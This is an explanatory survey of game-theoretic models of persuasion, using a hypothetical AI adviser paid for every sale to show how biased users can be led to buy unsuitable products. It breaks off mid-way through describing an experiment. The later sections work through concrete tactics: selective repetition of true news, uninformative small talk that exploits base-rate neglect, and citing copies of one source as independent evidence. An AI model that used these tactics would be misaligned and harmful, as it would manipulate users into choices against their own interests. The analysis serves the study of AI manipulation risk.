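# Formal models of AI persuasion through framing and cognitive bias

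## The standard persuasion game and what it leaves out

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone does by changing what they think. Economists study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. A common starting point is a model called Bayesian persuasion, in which one party influences another only by giving information, and the other draws exactly the conclusions that the information supports. Language models now advise people on purchases, money, health and politics, and whoever runs an AI adviser may want a different outcome from the one that is best for the person asking. Such an adviser can also choose its words, repeat itself, slant known facts, or exploit a familiar weakness in how people judge risk. The standard model leaves out these means of persuasion, and formal work on AI persuasion adds them.

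*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes three ways to change what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and changing what they know. It defines persuasion as only the third.

### The adviser example

Suppose an AI adviser wants a user to buy a product that suits 30% of users. The user gains 1 from buying if the product suits them, loses 1 if it does not, and gets 0 from not buying. If p is the probability that the product suits the user, buying is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the user buys when p is at least 0.5. The adviser earns 1 from every sale, suitable or not.

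The adviser is the *sender* and the user is the *receiver*. The *state* is the fact that matters to the decision and that the user does not know, here whether the product suits them. The *prior* is the probability before any message arrives, here 30%, and the *posterior* is the probability after a message. The sender first chooses a *signaling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of sending each message in each state, and the receiver sees the scheme. The state is then drawn at random, and a message is sent according to the scheme. The receiver reads the message, updates by Bayes' rule and acts.

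This example relabels one from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the original, 30% of defendants are guilty, a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

An adviser that tells everyone the same thing sells nothing, because 0.3 is below 0.5. An adviser that reveals the state sells to the 30% whom the product suits. It can do better by blurring the two states together. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action, so two messages are enough here, "buy" and "don't buy". Let x be the probability of "buy" when the product suits and y the probability of "buy" when it does not. After "buy", Bayes' rule gives

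p = 0.3x / (0.3x + 0.7y).

The user follows the recommendation if this is at least 0.5, which means 0.7y ≤ 0.3x, or y ≤ 3x/7. Total sales are 0.3x + 0.7y. Both terms are largest when x = 1 and y = 3/7, which gives sales of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Out of 100 users, then, the adviser recommends the product to all 30 whom it suits and to 30 of the 70 whom it does not. All 60 buy. They know that the product suits only 30 in 100, they know how the adviser chooses its recommendations, and they know why it chooses them that way. A user who hears "buy" faces an even chance, which is just good enough. The other 40 hear "don't buy" and can be certain that the product is wrong for them. (An even chance leaves the user indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Little hangs on this: with y = 0.42 instead of 3/7, the user strictly prefers to buy and sales are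 still 59.4%.)

Thirty users gain 1 and thirty lose 1, so the average gain is zero, the same as it would be without the adviser. With full disclosure, the average gain would have been 0.3.

The same pattern appears in an advertising example from the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), in which a firm designs a campaign for a product of uncertain quality at a fixed price. Under the firm's best campaign, everyone who buys is only just willing to, and everyone who declines is sure that the product is not worth the price. This is because the firm gains no sales by improving the opinion of someone who already buys, and loses no sales by worsening the opinion of someone who already declines.

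### Choosing beliefs instead of messages

Averaging the user's posteriors over the two messages gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any signaling scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior, and they prove that every such distribution can be produced by some signaling scheme. In that scheme, the probability of a message in a given state is the posterior on that state times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior on that state. For "buy" when the product does not suit the user, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

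So the sender can choose a distribution of beliefs directly instead of choosing messages. The adviser's payoff is 0 when the user's belief p is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If a scheme leaves the user sometimes at belief 0 and sometimes at 0.5, the adviser's average payoff lies on the straight line joining those two points on the payoff graph. The best average payoff at each prior is therefore the height of the smallest concave function on or above the graph, and finding that function is called *concavification*. Here the function is 2p up to p = 0.5 and 1 afterwards, so the adviser's best average payoff at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

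Kamenica recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the technique in the 1960s, before it was applied to persuasion, while working for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. One worry there was that American behavior in negotiations might reveal the country's arsenal to the Soviets.

The graph also shows when persuasion helps the adviser. At any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5, the line is above the step, so the adviser gains. Users at 0.3 would not have bought anyway, so the adviser loses no sales by lowering the belief of 40 users to 0, and can raise the other 60 to the threshold. At a prior of 0.6, the user would buy unprompted, and the adviser could do no better than to say nothing. One can draw such graphs only for two or three states. With more states, the geometry still yields qualitative results, but computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard in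 general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting problems that have no known fast solution.

### Commitment

All of this assumes *commitment*, meaning that the adviser fixes its signaling scheme in advance and cannot depart from it, and that the user knows the scheme. Without commitment, an adviser that learned the product did not suit the user would say "buy" every time instead of three times in seven. A user who expects this will ignore the recommendation.

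Other models of communication give the sender less power. In *cheap talk*, which goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender can send any message without penalty, whatever the state. In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum, with models in between where the sender can lie but incurs a penalty.

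In the adviser example with cheap talk, if any message led to a sale, the adviser would send it to every user. The message would then carry no information, so users' belief that the product is suitable would stay at 0.3 and nobody would buy. With verifiable disclosure, an adviser that knows the state proves suitability whenever it can. Users therefore learn to treat silence as evidence that the product is unsuitable, and exactly the 30% for whom it is suitable buy.

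| Rule for the adviser | Share who buy | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | 0 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 30% | 0.3 |
| Commitment to a signaling scheme | 60% | 0 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the last row is an upper bound. If the sender can work only through a Bayesian receiver's beliefs, no game gives the sender more than commitment does. They also argue that commitment is less unusual than it seems. Prosecutors are legally required to hand over evidence that favors the accused, medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and a school's grading policy is public. These examples leave open whether an AI adviser is in a similar position.

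### What Bayes' rule forbids

The standard model places tight limits on the sender, which makes it useful for studying other kinds of influence. It still has a bad reputation among newcomers because it lets a sender double its sales to fully informed customers.

The tightest limit concerns wording. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the product suits, divided by its probability if it does not. For the adviser's "buy" the ratio is 1 ÷ 3/7 = 7/3, and it turns prior odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. Nothing else about the message enters the formula. Suppose the adviser has twenty ways of saying "buy", some dry and some gushing, and picks one at random each time. Every version has the ratio 7/3, so every version must take the user to exactly 0.5. Repetition fails for the same reason: once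 the user has read the recommendation, an automatic second copy is equally likely in both states and has a ratio of 1. As Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, put it, the correlations between states and signals are all that matters in such models. Tone can still count as evidence. If the adviser gushes more often when the product really suits, a Bayesian user will take the gushing into account, and will be right to.

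Bayes plausibility also means that the sender cannot move beliefs on average. If a user spent money in proportion to p instead of making a single yes-or-no purchase, average spending would be the same under every signaling scheme, so the adviser would gain nothing from any of them. In the original example, the adviser gains only because buying has a threshold. Within each state, the average belief does move toward the truth. Under the adviser's best scheme, users whom the product suits go from 0.3 to 0.5, and users whom it does not suit go from 0.3 to an average of 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21.

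Finally, the receiver never does worse on average than by ignoring the sender, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote to the working paper. A user who knows the scheme can always disregard the message, and so follows it only when following is at least as good. But thirty users in every hundred still buy something that does not suit them and would have been better off never meeting the adviser.

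The user's knowledge of the scheme matters even more. If users wrongly believe that the adviser says "buy" only when the product suits them, the adviser can recommend it to everybody. All of them buy, and their average gain is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Each user still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but starts from a false belief about when the adviser says "buy".

Heavy sales are therefore weak evidence that customers are irrational. As the example shows, 60% of customers can buy a product that suits only 30% of them without any error in reasoning. Kamenica and Gentzkow made a similar point in 2009, when models of receivers who are not perfect Bayesians already existed. They argued that judging evidence of irrational persuasion first requires knowing how far a rational receiver can be persuaded. Better evidence of irrationality would be a change in behavior when the wording changes but the information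 does not.

### The disease problem

Psychologists had such evidence thirty years before the model existed. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one, students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs based on exact scientific estimates of their consequences.

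A group of 152 students read the options in terms of lives saved. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" and a "2/3 probability that no people will be saved". 72% of the students chose A and 28% chose B.

Another 155 students read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Program D offered a "1/3 probability that nobody will die" and a "2/3 probability that 600 people will die". In this group, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

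If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so programs A and C are the same, and so are B and D. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical", yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that sensitivity fades with distance from that point. "Saved" sets the reference point at everyone dying, and "die" sets it at everyone living. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Likewise, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than a certain 400. Their theory also holds that people underweight moderate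 and high probabilities, which further favors the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses.

No signaling scheme can reproduce this result with a Bayesian receiver whose payoffs stay fixed, because each questionnaire stated the consequences and their probabilities in full, leaving no hidden state for the wording to reveal. One Bayesian reply is that respondents did not know why they had received a particular wording and may have taken "will be saved" as a hint about which program the questioner favored. This is hard to rule out from these data alone, but the hint would have to be strong enough to change half the respondents' choices on a question that already gave them the exact figures.

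### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, unlike coercion, and divides it into two kinds. An AI's output is *rationally persuasive* if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behavior, beliefs or preferences by giving them "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". It is *manipulative* if it is likely to do so "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in a way that tends to make people's decisions less their own or less sound. Deception, which creates a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

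Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep the division and separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does *process harm*, because it works around a person's ability to deliberate. It does *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interest. They also require a rational persuader's goals to be transparent.

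By these definitions, the adviser with its 3/7 rule probably counts as a rational persuader, even though thirty people bought the wrong product. The user knows what the adviser wants and how it picks its messages, and each message is correct evidence of a known strength. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can end badly when a person lacks important information. But the adviser's classification depends entirely on the commitment assumption. If the adviser hides its rule, so that users take "buy" for a sincere judgment about their own case, the same messages misrepresent the facts.

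Both wordings of the disease problem are true, and an adviser describing the programs has to use one or both. Tversky and Kahneman concede that in this case it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up. So to judge whether a wording was manipulative, one has to ask not only whether it changed a choice but also whether the speaker picked it to exploit that effect. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as disputed among researchers.

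Game theory lets us ask which part of the receiver's calculation the sender has changed. This is a more mechanical question, and answering it does not settle that dispute.

### Where other influence can enter

A Bayesian user reaches a decision using a prior, a view of how likely the evidence would be in each state, a rule for combining the two, and payoffs. In the standard game, the sender controls the evidence but cannot change any of these four. Outside the standard game, a sender can change any of them to influence the user without providing information.

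The obvious part of the standard game to change is the rule for combining prior and evidence, because people often revise their beliefs too much or too little when they learn something. Theorists represent this error with a *distortion function*, which turns the correct posterior into the belief the person actually holds. A sender who knows the function can design messages that take the error into account.

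A sender can also influence a receiver before providing any evidence. Dütting and colleagues model framing as a message, such as a brand's slogan, that the sender picks without knowing the state and that changes the receiver's prior. The receiver then applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the changed prior. The guarantee about ignoring the sender therefore loses much of its value, because the slogan may still lead a user to buy even if they ignore every later recommendation.

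Sometimes the user already has the evidence, such as a page of mixed reviews, and the adviser suggests a way to read it, such as counting only the recent ones. The adviser doesn't change the reviews, only how likely the user thinks such reviews would be if the product suited them. Economists call this *model persuasion*. It cannot arise in the standard game because the receiver already knows exactly how each message comes about.

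Framing can also change the receiver's payoffs, which Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender cannot do. Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem in this way, since their respondents were told the probabilities and differed in how they valued the outcomes. They also give a commercial example, which they credit to the economist Richard Thaler. When shops proposed to charge more for paying by credit card, the card industry asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge, because customers mind a surcharge more than missing a discount. In the adviser example, suppose the wording makes a user feel a missed opportunity as a loss of 4/3 whenever the product would have suited them. Not buying is then worth −4p/3 instead of zero, so the user buys when 2p − 1 ≥ −4p/3, that is, when p is at least 0.3. This user buys at the prior, with an accurate belief and no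 evidence.

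## Receivers who update their beliefs in a biased way

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) is the main treatment of persuasion when the receiver gives the prior or the evidence the wrong weight. The sender still commits to a signaling scheme and reasons by Bayes' rule, since someone who works hard at persuading will probably also work hard at getting the probabilities right. The receiver knows the scheme and picks the best action given their beliefs. Their only error is in the beliefs themselves, and the sender knows how those beliefs are biased.

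### From the correct posterior to the believed one

The method adds a distortion step to the standard game. For each message, the modeler computes the correct Bayesian posterior, q, and applies the distortion function D to get D(q), the belief the user actually holds. The modeler then finds the action the user takes at D(q) and the sender's payoff from it, and plots that payoff against q. Finally, the modeler concavifies this graph and evaluates the result at the prior.

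The graph has q on its horizontal axis rather than D(q) because the user's error changes what they conclude from a message but not how often the message arrives. The correct posteriors must therefore still average to the prior, and all the methods used to solve the standard game still apply, with a different payoff graph.

The method works only if a distortion function exists, and some kinds of error have none. De Clippel and Zhang prove that one exists exactly when the user's belief after a message depends only on the prior and on how likely that message was in each state relative to the other states. The message's label and the other messages the adviser could have sent must not affect the belief. A user who reads each section of a report separately and then averages the conclusions fails this test, because two reports that support the same correct posterior can leave that user with different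 beliefs.

The simplest rule that passes is *linear underreaction*, also called conservative Bayesianism, in which the user moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior:

D(q) = λq + (1 − λ) × prior.

Here λ is the weight on the correct posterior. A user with λ = 1 is Bayesian, and a user with λ = 0 never changes their mind. Papers on this subject use α or χ for the weight on the prior, and α also has an unrelated meaning.

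In the adviser example, take λ = 0.8. The user buys when 0.8q + 0.06 is at least 0.5, so the adviser needs a correct posterior of 0.55 instead of 0.5. The payoff graph is the same step as before, shifted right to 0.55. Its concavification rises in a straight line from 0 to the new step, and at the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.3/0.55, or 54.5%. Out of 100 users, the adviser still recommends the product to all 30 whom it suits, but to only 24.5 of the other 70, compared with 30 if users were Bayesian.

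The user's average gain is 0.3 − 0.245 = 0.055, while the Bayesian user gained nothing. A user who hears "buy" thinks the chances are even, but they are actually 55%. The adviser has to offer better evidence to persuade this stubborn user, and the user benefits from that evidence.

In every scheme where all the suited users buy, the average gain is 0.6 minus the share of users who buy. A bias therefore protects users if it keeps that share below 60% and harms them if it pushes the share higher. Under linear underreaction, the share who buy is 3λ/(3λ + 2), so more stubborn users, who have a lower λ, are better protected until λ falls to 2/7. At λ = 0.5, 43% buy and the average gain is 0.17. At λ = 2/7, the adviser can sell only by revealing the truth, and the average gain reaches its maximum of 0.3. Below 2/7, even proof that the product is suitable leaves the user's belief under 0.5, so nobody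 buys and the gain drops to zero.

### Neglecting the base rate

The second rule, which the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, is the one that most studies of biased updating use. It puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b.

Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. The user infers too little from evidence if b is below 1 and too much if b is above 1. The user gives the prior too much weight if a is above 1 and too little if a is below 1. Psychologists call underweighting the prior *base-rate neglect*. A typical example is a patient who tests positive for a rare disease and considers the test's accuracy but forgets how rare the disease is.

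Suppose the user has a = 0.5 and b = 1. The prior odds of 3 to 7 are 0.43, and their square root is 0.65, so this user behaves as if the product suited about 40% of people. A "buy" recommendation needs a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.65 = 1.53 to bring them to even odds, compared with 2.33 for a Bayesian. The adviser can therefore recommend the product to 65% of the people it does not suit. Total sales are 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 76%, and the user loses about 0.16 on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow's guarantee that the receiver never does worse than by ignoring the sender no longer holds. The user has no way of noticing the loss, because a recommendation that is right 40% of the time looks to them like an even bet.

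When the user decides, linear underreaction protects them by pulling their belief back toward 0.3, away from buying, while base-rate neglect harms them by pulling it toward 0.5, where the adviser wants it.

De Clippel and Zhang find the same split in a richer example, where a product's quality can take any value between 0 and 1 and the customer's belief is pulled toward a fixed reference belief. If the pull is against the product, the firm's profit falls as the bias grows. The customer's real average payoff rises, because a perfectly rational customer in this setting buys too often, until it reaches the best they could get with full information. Any stronger bias lowers that payoff, and eventually no evidence can persuade the customer to buy. If the pull favors the product, the customer does best with no bias. In the adviser example, a loyal customer who puts weight 0.2 on the belief that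 the brand is always right for them buys at a correct posterior of 0.375. The adviser sells to 80% of such customers, and they lose 0.2 each on average. Once that weight reaches 2/7, the adviser can sell to everyone with a message that has no content.

De Clippel and Zhang show that if the adviser can't tell which type of user it faces, it can average the types' payoff graphs, weighting each by the probability of that type, and concavify the result. Suppose some users are Bayesian and the rest are stubborn, with λ = 0.8. The adviser can aim for a posterior of 0.5, which persuades only the Bayesian users, or 0.55, which persuades both groups. Aiming for 0.55 is better for the adviser once stubborn users make up more than one in eleven, and it also gives the Bayesian users better recommendations. The Bayesian users lose this benefit if the adviser can estimate each person's λ from their earlier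 responses.

### Why recommending an action may no longer be enough

In the standard game, the sender can do just as well using only messages that recommend an action, a result known as the *revelation principle*. If two different messages both lead the user to buy, the sender can replace them with a single message, "buy". The new Bayesian posterior is a weighted average of the two old ones, and a user who would buy at either of those beliefs would also buy at any belief in between.

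The last step can fail when the user is biased. The correct posterior after the merged message is still an average of the correct posteriors after the two original messages, but the user holds a distorted version of it, which may not lie between the two original distorted beliefs.

Suppose that a laptop is equally likely to be good for travel, good for home use, or bad for the user. The user gains 1 from a laptop that is good for either purpose and loses 3 from a bad one, so they buy if the probability that it is bad is at most 25%. The adviser says "great for travel" when that is true, "great for home" when that is true, and picks one of the two by coin toss when the laptop is bad. The correct posterior after "great for travel" is 2/3 for travel and 1/3 for bad. The probability that the laptop is bad is still 1/3, as it was before the message, so a Bayesian would not buy.

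A user with a = 1 and b = 2 overreacts to evidence. Since the prior is uniform, this rule squares the correct posteriors and rescales them. The odds against a bad laptop go from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, so the user puts the chance of a bad laptop at 20% and buys. The same happens after "great for home". But if the adviser drops the irrelevant detail and merges the two messages into "buy", it says "buy" in every state, the user's estimate of the chance of a bad laptop stays at one third, and the user doesn't buy.

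De Clippel and Zhang show that, with three or more states and a one-to-one distortion function, the revelation principle holds exactly when the function maps straight lines to straight lines. Linear underreaction and base-rate neglect with b = 1 meet this condition, but Grether's rule with any other b does not. With only two states, the principle holds if a higher correct posterior always gives a higher belief, so the adviser in the example still needs only the messages "buy" and "don't buy". Even when the principle fails, an adviser that has a best scheme never needs more messages than there are states.

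### No bias is best for every sender

De Clippel and Zhang say that a sender unambiguously prefers one updating rule to another if it can do at least as well with the first in every problem, whatever the actions and payoffs. They prove that no two different rules with one-to-one distortion functions can be ranked this way. Bayes' rule is one of these, so compared with a receiver who uses any other such rule, a Bayesian is easier to persuade in some problems and harder in others.

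A bias that makes some beliefs easier to induce makes others harder to induce. The user with base-rate neglect is easy to sell to, but suppose a competitor wants this user to drop the product from their shortlist, which happens once they believe its chance of suiting them is at most 0.2. The competitor can bring 87.5% of Bayesian users to that point, but only about 81% of users with base-rate neglect, because the bias pulls their belief up toward even odds.

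A sender can benefit from linear underreaction even though it only ever shrinks the set of beliefs the sender can produce. A more stubborn receiver is never better for a sender who cares only about the action, as the adviser does, but it can be better for one who also cares about the state. De Clippel and Zhang give an example in which an employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager on a new venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. Both want Abe to run the venture if it is good and avoid it if it is bad, but if the manager becomes more than 80% sure that it is good, she gives it to Bob. With a Bayesian manager, Abe must keep his evidence vague, and his best expected payoff is 0.25. With λ = 0.9, the manager believes only 4/5 when the correct posterior is 5/6, so Abe can give clearer evidence without losing the job, and his payoff rises to 0.3.

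### Several messages in a row

An adviser in a chat can send many messages and choose each in light of what came before. This gives the adviser no advantage over a Bayesian user, because a single message can always have the same effect as the whole sequence. It can matter a great deal when the user is biased, but modellers first have to specify how the bias operates over time. They usually assume that the user applies the biased rule after every message and uses the resulting belief as the prior for the next one.

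*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies users who never become completely certain of anything but whom repetition can bring arbitrarily close to certainty. Its main example is linear underreaction. For a user with λ = 0.8, proof that the product is suitable raises their belief that it is suitable from 0.3 to 0.86. A Bayesian would already be certain after the first proof, but a second raises this user's belief to 0.97.

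Repetition can be benign. After one proof of suitability, a very stubborn user with λ = 0.2 reaches a belief of only 0.44 and doesn't buy. A second proof raises the belief to 0.55, and the user buys. If the adviser reveals the state twice to everybody, exactly those users the product suits buy it. Azrieli and Das show that when sender and receiver want the same thing, repeating the truth can bring both arbitrarily close to the full-information payoff.

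An adviser whose interests differ from the user's can repeat news selectively. For the user in the first section, who spends in proportion to their belief, no signaling scheme changes average spending. Linear underreaction alone does not alter this, since the distorted beliefs also average to 0.3. But suppose the adviser reveals the state to a user with λ = 0.8 and then repeats the news only if it is good. The user's belief is 0.06 after hearing bad news once and 0.97 after hearing good news twice. The average belief rises to 0.33 solely because of the selective repetition, even though every message is true.

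The adviser can also go back to users who have already heard "don't buy". Azrieli and Das show this with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, and the result carries over to the adviser. After "don't buy", the product is certainly unsuitable, but a user with λ = 0.8 still sees a 6% chance that it is suitable. The adviser then offers a second check, which always returns "buy after all" for a suitable product and does so 4.1% of the time for an unsuitable one. "Buy after all" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 24.5 in favour of suitability. A correct update would raise the user's belief from 6% to 61%, but the user's caution limits it to 50%, and they buy. The second check raises sales from 54.5% to 56.4%.

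Azrieli and Das consider problems in which a user chooses between two actions and the sender wants a particular one. They prove that, for the kind of users they study, the sender gains from a sequence in every such problem if and only if the bias never shifts all the beliefs a scheme can produce to the same side of the prior. Linear underreaction meets this condition.

However long the chat, the adviser cannot sell to a larger share of stubborn users than of Bayesian users, so these gains only recover some of the sales lost to stubbornness. Among Bayesian users whom the product does not suit, the average belief that it suits them cannot rise, whatever the adviser sends. Azrieli and Das note that this also holds under linear underreaction. By their argument, sales in the adviser example cannot exceed 72%. Working with odds instead of probabilities gives a tighter limit. Among unsuited users,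 a Bayesian's average odds never rise above the initial 3/7, and underreaction can only lower them. At most 3/7 of unsuited users can therefore ever reach even odds, which limits total sales to 60%.

### When timing matters

Base-rate neglect has no such ceiling. Suppose that before making its recommendation the adviser sends a message that it would send in either state, such as "Let me look into that for you." The likelihood ratio is 1, so a Bayesian's belief stays at 0.3. But the neglectful user discounts the prior whenever they update, even on an uninformative message. Their odds go from 0.43 to its square root, 0.65, and they now believe the product has a 40% chance of suiting them. When the recommendation arrives, they discount the prior again, which raises the odds to 0.81. The adviser can now say "buy" to 81% of the unsuited users. Sales rise from 76% to 87%, and the user's average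 loss rises from 0.16 to 0.27.

The underlying problem is that this user treats their own earlier conclusions as a base rate, and so neglects them too. Suppose they read two independent reviews, each twice as likely if the product is suitable than if it is not. If they take in both at once, they end up at 72%. If they read one after the other, they end up at 70%, because when they read the second they underweight what they concluded from the first. The economist Martin Cripps calls an updating rule *divisible* if it gives the same answer either way.

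In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) proves that if the receiver's updating rule is divisible, the sender's best payoff is the same with one message as with two in every persuasion problem. If the rule is not divisible, the sender strictly prefers one or the other in at least one problem. For divisible rules, the result extends to longer sequences of messages. It assumes that the receiver acts only after the last message.

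The theorem also requires that a distortion function exists and is well behaved. The user must not rule out a state that the evidence leaves open, small changes in the prior or the evidence must not make their belief jump, and different correct posteriors must lead to different beliefs. The last condition, which is more restrictive, is that the user's belief after conclusive evidence must not depend on their prior.

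Grether's rule satisfies all of this, and it is divisible exactly when a = 1. Over- or underreacting to evidence therefore doesn't make the timing of messages matter, but misweighting the prior does. Under mild further conditions, a divisible rule transforms the prior in some fixed way, applies Bayes' rule, and reverses the transformation. A user with such a rule is applying Bayes' rule to transformed beliefs, so the order and grouping of messages make no difference. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) derives a similar characterization in a different way.

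Linear underreaction fails the condition on conclusive evidence, since proof moves the user's belief only to λ + (1 − λ) × prior, which is less than 1. Kobayashi's second theorem is for rules, such as linear underreaction, under which an empty message leaves beliefs unchanged. It covers senders who care only about the action, and it replaces divisibility with a weaker condition. Linear underreaction fails this weaker condition too, which is consistent with Azrieli and Das's examples.

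Even when the rule is not divisible, timing can be irrelevant in some persuasion problems, though not in all of them. In games like the adviser's, with two states and a sender who always wants the same action, Kobayashi finds that base-rate neglect makes a sequence worth more, while giving the prior too much weight leaves its value unchanged.

The theorem also distinguishes between users who look identical when the adviser sends only one message. In the adviser example, only the ratio of a to b matters in that case, so a user with a = 0.5 and b = 1 and a user with a = 1 and b = 2 both buy 76% of the time under the adviser's best scheme. Small talk can make only the first user easier to persuade, so an adviser that wants to exploit a sequence of messages has to know more than how often people buy.

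The effect of empty messages depends on the assumption that the user re-updates after every message, however trivial. If the adviser sends enough of them, the neglectful user forgets the prior completely, arrives at even odds and will buy on almost no evidence. Kobayashi considers this kind of result unnatural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. Azrieli and Das point out that if the user instead tracks the evidence correctly and applies the bias once, at the end, the sender gains nothing from sending a sequence of messages. They also cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which many subjects' new beliefs depended on more than their previous belief and the latest signal, which is evidence against the usual assumption that only those two matter. The 87% figure is best read as what could happen to a user who loses track of the base rate a little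 more with each turn of the conversation.

### Mistaking copies for independent evidence

Suppose the adviser cites three review sites to support its recommendation, and all three relied on the same laboratory test. A user who counts this as three pieces of evidence has *correlation neglect*. They understand how reliable each source is on its own but assume the sources are independent given the state. No distortion function describes this error, because the user's belief depends on how the adviser splits up its evidence as well as on the correct posterior.

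*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) shows that a sender has almost unlimited power over a receiver who treats correlated messages as independent. If the adviser sends m copies of its recommendation, the user raises the likelihood ratio of one copy to the power m. Each copy can then be much weaker than a single recommendation would need to be, and the adviser can say "buy" to a fraction (3/7)^(1/m) of the unsuited users. The table compares this with base-rate neglect, where the adviser sends empty messages and then one recommendation.

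| Number of messages | Base-rate neglect: share who buy | Correlation neglect: share who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94% |

Users with correlation neglect update as Bayesians when they receive a single message. If they receive enough copies of it, they all buy, and their average loss approaches 0.4, the same as for users who wrongly trust the adviser to recommend only suitable products.

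Sending copies of a message is enough for a sender that wants the same action in every state. Levy and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with enough messages, the sender can bring the receiver as close as it likes to any belief it chooses in each state, even the opposite of the truth. The probability of this approaches one as the number of messages grows.

They illustrate this with an "evil" sender. Two states, 0 and 1, are equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to assign a probability of at least 2/3 to the wrong state. With one signal, the sender succeeds a third of the time. Sending copies of the same signal raises the success rate, but never above one half, because a signal that points to state 1 must occur more often in state 1 than in state 0. To succeed more than half the time, the sender has to send signals that disagree with each other.

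A sender can fool a receiver who treats correlated signals as independent, even if each signal is as accurate as the receiver believes. For example, three signals might each be right two thirds of the time. In state 1, the sender makes all three right half the time and exactly one right the other half, so each signal is right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. When only one is right, the receiver sees two signals for state 0 and one for state 1. They treat the signals as independent, so one signal for each state cancels out, and they conclude that state 0 has probability 2/3. The sender does the reverse in state 0, so it fools the receiver half the time in either state. With ten signals it can do so two thirds of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of signals grows. A receiver who understood the arrangement would never be fooled, because they would know that the minority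 signal is right whenever the three signals split two to one.

Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, in which the sender has full commitment and as many signals as it wants, and the receiver suspects no connection between the signals. They leave open what happens if the receiver suspects some correlation. De Clippel and Zhang's result that biases cannot be ranked does not apply to correlation neglect. The sender can always send a single message, to which the receiver responds like a Bayesian, so correlation neglect is never worse for the sender than Bayes' rule and is often much better.

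When the adviser is an AI, this is probably the most worrying bias in this section. A language model can easily restate one point in several forms or attribute it to several sources, and the user often cannot check whether these are independent. Linear underreaction, by contrast, limits how far the adviser can persuade the user, however much it says.

### Do people behave like Bayesian receivers?

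*On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) reports an experiment that closely matches the persuasion game. Tang and Ho asked 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 20 questions each. Each question showed two urns, X and Y, the chance that the computer would pick each one, and the share of red and blue balls in each. The computer picked an urn and drew a ball from it. The worker saw the ball's color and guessed the urn, earning three cents for a correct answer. The urn corresponds to the state, the mix of balls to the signaling scheme, and a red ball to "buy". As in the theory, the worker knew the scheme.

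Half the workers had a prior of 0.4 for urn X and the other half 0.2. Tang and Ho chose the mix of balls in each urn so that a red ball led to the same eight correct posteriors in both groups, from 0.2 to 0.9. For example, if urn X held only red balls, the correct posterior after a red ball was 0.5 when urn Y was 67% red in the first group and 25% red in the second.

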